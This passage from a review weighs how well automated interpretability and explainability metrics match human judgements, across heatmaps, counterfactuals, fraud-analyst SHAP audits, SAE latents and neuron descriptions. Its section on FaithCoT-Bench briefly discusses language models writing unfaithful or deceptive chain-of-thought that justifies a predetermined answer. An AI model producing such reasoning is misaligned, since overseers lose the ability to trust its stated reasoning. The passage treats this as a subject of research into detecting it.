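The design made high correlations unlikely. The comparison used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right decision was always to accept the label, and a heatmap that made people accept everything would have scored perfectly. Also, only two participants judged some of the images with a given heatmap. If the true chance of a right answer averaged 85% across images, with a standard deviation of 10 points, two answers per image would have a reliability of about 0.15. Even a perfect metric would then reach a correlation of only 0.38.

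The same study shows why people's decisions can't validate a heatmap's faithfulness. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. On a mix of ordinary and deliberately altered ImageNet photographs, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw GradCAM heatmaps and 72.4% for people who saw no heatmap. A heatmap can evidently be as useful as GradCAM's without containing information about the classifier.

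The March 2026 study of counterfactual explanations collected ratings from 167 people. Each explanation showed which changes to a case would have changed the model's output, and about 24 people rated it on five questions, such as whether it was understandable and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score. This suggests that people mostly rated their general impression, and that the five questions don't provide five independent standards for testing a metric.

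Across all 85 explanations, only one metric had a significant correlation with the combined score. This was the trust score (r = 0.31), which measures whether the changed case lies closer to examples of its new class than to examples of other classes. The results differed sharply between datasets:

| Dataset | Explanations | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, at −0.38 to −0.64 |
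| Obesity levels | 30 | Several metrics correlated positively with ratings, at 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | No significant correlations |

The researchers concluded that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But on the published scale, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If they didn't, both preferences are the other way round. Either way, the change of sign between datasets is a problem for the metrics.

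The ratings also varied little, perhaps because every explanation came from the same method. The combined scores had a standard deviation of 0.22. If individual scores for one explanation had a standard deviation of 0.7, averages of 24 people's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.14 by chance, and noise would account for about 40% of the variance in the combined scores. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. Its results therefore rule out the possibility that a metric closely tracks ratings on every dataset, but they do not rule out a modest relationship.

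*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) tested metrics in a more realistic setting. The audit compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for missing features. 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, judging in each whether a case was risky. They always had the model's score, but in some reviews no explanation.

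The table gives results for four versions. The insertion score measures how quickly the model regains confidence as the most important features are added back. The other columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is measured against the average explanation, and confidence and accuracy against no explanation.

| Substitute for missing features | Insertion score (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
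|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Zero | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| A separate random value for each feature | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The two versions with the best insertion scores were among the least clear. Across all eight versions, the published averages give a Spearman's rho of −0.67 between insertion score and clarity, and −0.60 between sparsity and clarity. Neither correlation is statistically significant with only eight versions. In a separate analysis of individual cases, which adjusted for difficulty and experience, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no metric predicted greater clarity or confidence, and that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

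Three of the eight versions clearly raised confidence, but none reliably improved accuracy. A metric that predicted confidence well could therefore give high scores to explanations that make analysts more confident but no more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is imprecise, however. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80% of the time without explanations, the upper end would mean they were right 87% of the time with them. The audit tested whether the metrics predict clarity and confidence, but not whether they predict accuracy.

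### Stronger agreement for latents and visual features

Agreement was much higher in a July 2025 test of SAE latents. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) wanted to measure a latent's interpretability without first describing the latent in words. They showed a person or a language model five short texts, four that activated the latent and an intruder that did not, and asked which was the intruder. If the four texts mentioned prison sentences, for example, a text about football would be easy to pick out. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

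People averaged 65% over 56 latents from a small language model. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, so the latents covered most of the range. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores:

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection by Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
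| Intruder detection by QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder detection by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the texts' embeddings | 0.48 |

Each human score came from only 10 to 20 sets of texts. With 15 sets, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points, so a correlation of 0.84 may be close to the highest possible with scores this noisy.

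The lower correlations for fuzzing and detection don't necessarily mean these scores are bad. Both depend on a written description, so an interpretable latent with a poor description would score well on intruder detection and badly on the other two. With only 56 latents, the correlation of 0.50 also has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.27 to 0.67.

There are reasons to be cautious about the human scores. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew far more about latents than most people do. Two raters' scores on 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for scores made noisy by using only three to five sets of texts per latent. The raters seeing the same sets would explain the high correlation, but it would then show that they reacted alike to those texts, not that new texts would give similar scores.

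The markings may also have helped both people and language models find the intruder. Paulo and Belrose marked the words that activated the latent, and in the intruder they marked the same average number of words at random. If a latent is active on whole phrases, scattered marks could reveal the intruder. Repeating the test without marks would show how much they helped.

In a May 2026 study, Colin and colleagues compared two human tests. Participants saw examples of what activates a latent in an image model. In one test, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the latent in their own words. The researchers scored each description by how well it fitted the images and by how similar it was to other people's descriptions. For six models, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

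| Model | Clicks (chance is 50) | Fit of descriptions | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Click scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with their agreement. These correlations are high for two such different tasks, but they depend heavily on the two supervised models, which ranked in the top two on all three measures. Among the other four models, Spearman's rho is 0.8 between clicks and fit, 0.4 between clicks and agreement, and 0 between fit and agreement. Four models are too few to show that the measures disagree, but the tests clearly agree only that the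 two supervised models are the best.

Confidence was a poor guide to performance. Participants were most confident that they understood DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 came last on clicks and on agreement. A study that measured only confidence would have ranked it first.

The researchers also used an automated measure of how concentrated each latent's activity was within an image. Across the six models, it correlated with the three human measures, with a rho of 0.82 to 0.99. The correlation with clicks may be partly because the researchers used the same heatmap method to measure concentration and to score the clicks, though on different images.

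### What might explain the difference

The studies with strong agreement gave people a narrow task, such as picking one text out of five. In the studies with weak agreement, people gave a general opinion or made a decision that also depended on the case, their own knowledge and the model's confidence. An explanation has less influence on such a decision, so a metric of the explanation is less able to predict it.

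The metric and the human task also matched more closely where agreement was strong. Paulo and Belrose's results support this as an explanation. For the same latents and the same human scores, the correlation was 0.84 when the language model did the same task as the people, but only 0.50 for detection. Similarly, in the earlier study of concept-based explanations, cosine similarity between output words matched people's ratings of those words far better than their ratings of input words. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues compared a metric of whether a heatmap covers an object with decisions about whether a label is correct, and a good score on one gives little reason to expect a good score on the other.

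But the studies also differ in other ways. The latents ranged from unintelligible to obvious, while the counterfactual explanations had ratings similar to one another. One study correlated averages for six models, which are much less noisy than scores for single images. Without an experiment that changes only the task, the importance of a narrow task remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by showing the same heatmaps to two groups. One group would judge whether the label is right, and the other would predict which region has to be covered to change the label. If the conjecture is right, a metric based on covering regions should agree better with the second group.

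### Showing raters more than the top activations

A human study can also measure the wrong property. Many studies of neuron descriptions ask people only whether a description fits the images that activate the neuron most. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures only recall, which doesn't penalise descriptions that are too broad, as in the earlier pet neuron example. A metric that matched these ratings could have the same weakness.

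Their remedy is to ask people which images contain the described concept, then correlate the answers with the neuron's activity over the whole dataset. Having three raters label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one description. Raters on the crowdsourcing site were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rater would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

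Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by choosing images that matter more to the correlation. SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates whether each image contains the concept. Images are more likely to enter the sample if the neuron's activity and SigLIP's estimate are both far from average. To correct for the uneven sampling, each image then gets a weight:

estimated correlation = average over sampled images of [a × c × (1/N) / q]

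Here, a is the neuron's activity and c is the human label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. N is the number of images in the dataset, and q is the probability of choosing the image. This sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach a similar error.

To deal with mistakes, the researchers used Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and that two raters both report it. The probability that it is really there is:

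0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. The researchers also tried replacing the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If that estimate is 50%, the same two answers give a probability of 98%. This method was more accurate in their tests, but its results depend partly on SigLIP's estimates, so they can't be used as an independent test of SigLIP.

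The researchers used this approach to compare five methods for describing neurons, with 100 neurons from each of two image models. The human columns below use the fixed 1%:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
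| DnD | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

SigLIP and people ranked the methods identically for ViT-B/16. For ResNet-50, rho was 0.7, mainly because people ranked DnD second and SigLIP ranked it fourth. The human scores for DnD and CLIP-Dissect were too close to separate reliably, so the lower rho isn't strong evidence that SigLIP and people disagree. Rho rose to 0.9 when SigLIP's estimates also influenced the human scores, so mixing the two can exaggerate their agreement.

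### Expert labels for written reasoning

*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics for written reasoning against expert labels. Two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four language models and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and arguments that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance.

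The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so the labels depend on what is visible in the text. A model could write smooth, complete reasoning that had no effect on its answer, and the experts would probably call it faithful. The labels therefore test whether a metric can find reasoning that looks suspicious, whether or not it is unfaithful.

The two experts agreed very closely, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.81 and 0.97. But these values were calculated after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. The ceiling for a metric's agreement with experts should come from the labels they gave independently, before that discussion.

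The benchmark tests eleven methods, including random guessing. The next table gives each method's published F1 score for finding unfaithful reasoning, averaged over four sets of questions. The open models are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the closed ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three methods need probabilities that the researchers had only for the open models.

| Method | Open models | Closed models |
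|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole reasoning | 72.2 | 52.3 |
| Language model judges each step | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 52.1 | 37.6 |
| Tracing the answer's probability through the steps | 46.7 | – |
| Early answering | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 24.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| Information gain from the steps | 37.7 | – |
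| Perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) | 37.0 | – |
| Removing steps | 37.1 | 35.2 |

The language-model judges came closest to the experts, as expected, since both read the text and look for flaws. Methods that alter the reasoning test whether that reasoning affects the answer, which the experts could not observe. A low score for one of these methods could mean that it is a bad metric, or that it detects unfaithfulness the experts missed.

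Most of the methods also don't clearly beat a rule that calls all the reasoning unfaithful. About a third of the labelled reasoning was unfaithful, so this rule would have an F1 of about 50 over the whole dataset.

The judges scored lower on the closed models, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models write more deceptive reasoning. But the score for random guessing also fell, by 15 points, because the closed models had fewer unfaithful cases to find. The better judge beat random guessing by 32 points on the open models and by 28 on the closed ones, so most of the drop in the judges' scores may come from unfaithful reasoning being rarer in the closed models.

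### Language models in place of people

Language models are much cheaper than human raters, and many metrics already rely on them. *SAEBench* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to predict which of 14 texts activate a latent, citing an earlier finding that such judgements correlated with human ones. The intruder test results support replacing people with a language model when it does exactly the same task, but the choice of model matters. The correlation with human scores was 0.84 for the best model and 0.64 for the smallest.

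Even the best model usually scored latents lower than people did. A language model can therefore rank latents much as people would but misjudge how many of them people could understand. A cut-off such as "60% means interpretable" would need to be checked separately against human scores.

Agreement among language models is not a substitute for agreement with people. In the intruder test, the four larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with human scores. People saw fewer sets of texts, so their scores were noisier, which could explain the gap. But the models might also share mistakes that people don't make, and adding more language models to a panel wouldn't reveal this.

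Agreement between people and language models about a comparison also isn't enough to validate a metric. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that human ratings and simulation scores both differed little between three SAE designs. That would also happen if both measures were too insensitive to tell the designs apart.

The case for substituting a language model for people is weakest when the question is how an explanation affects people. In the fraud audit, explanations raised analysts' confidence without a detectable gain in accuracy. A language model's answers would reveal this only if the model reacted to explanations as analysts do, and its success at picking out intruders is little reason to assume that it does.

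A researcher who wants to save money can have people score a random sample of the explanations and have the language model score all of them. If the language model matches the average human score as well as an extra person would, the researcher can reasonably use its scores for the rest. The researcher should repeat the check for each new kind of explanation or task, because the correlations in these studies varied considerably with both.
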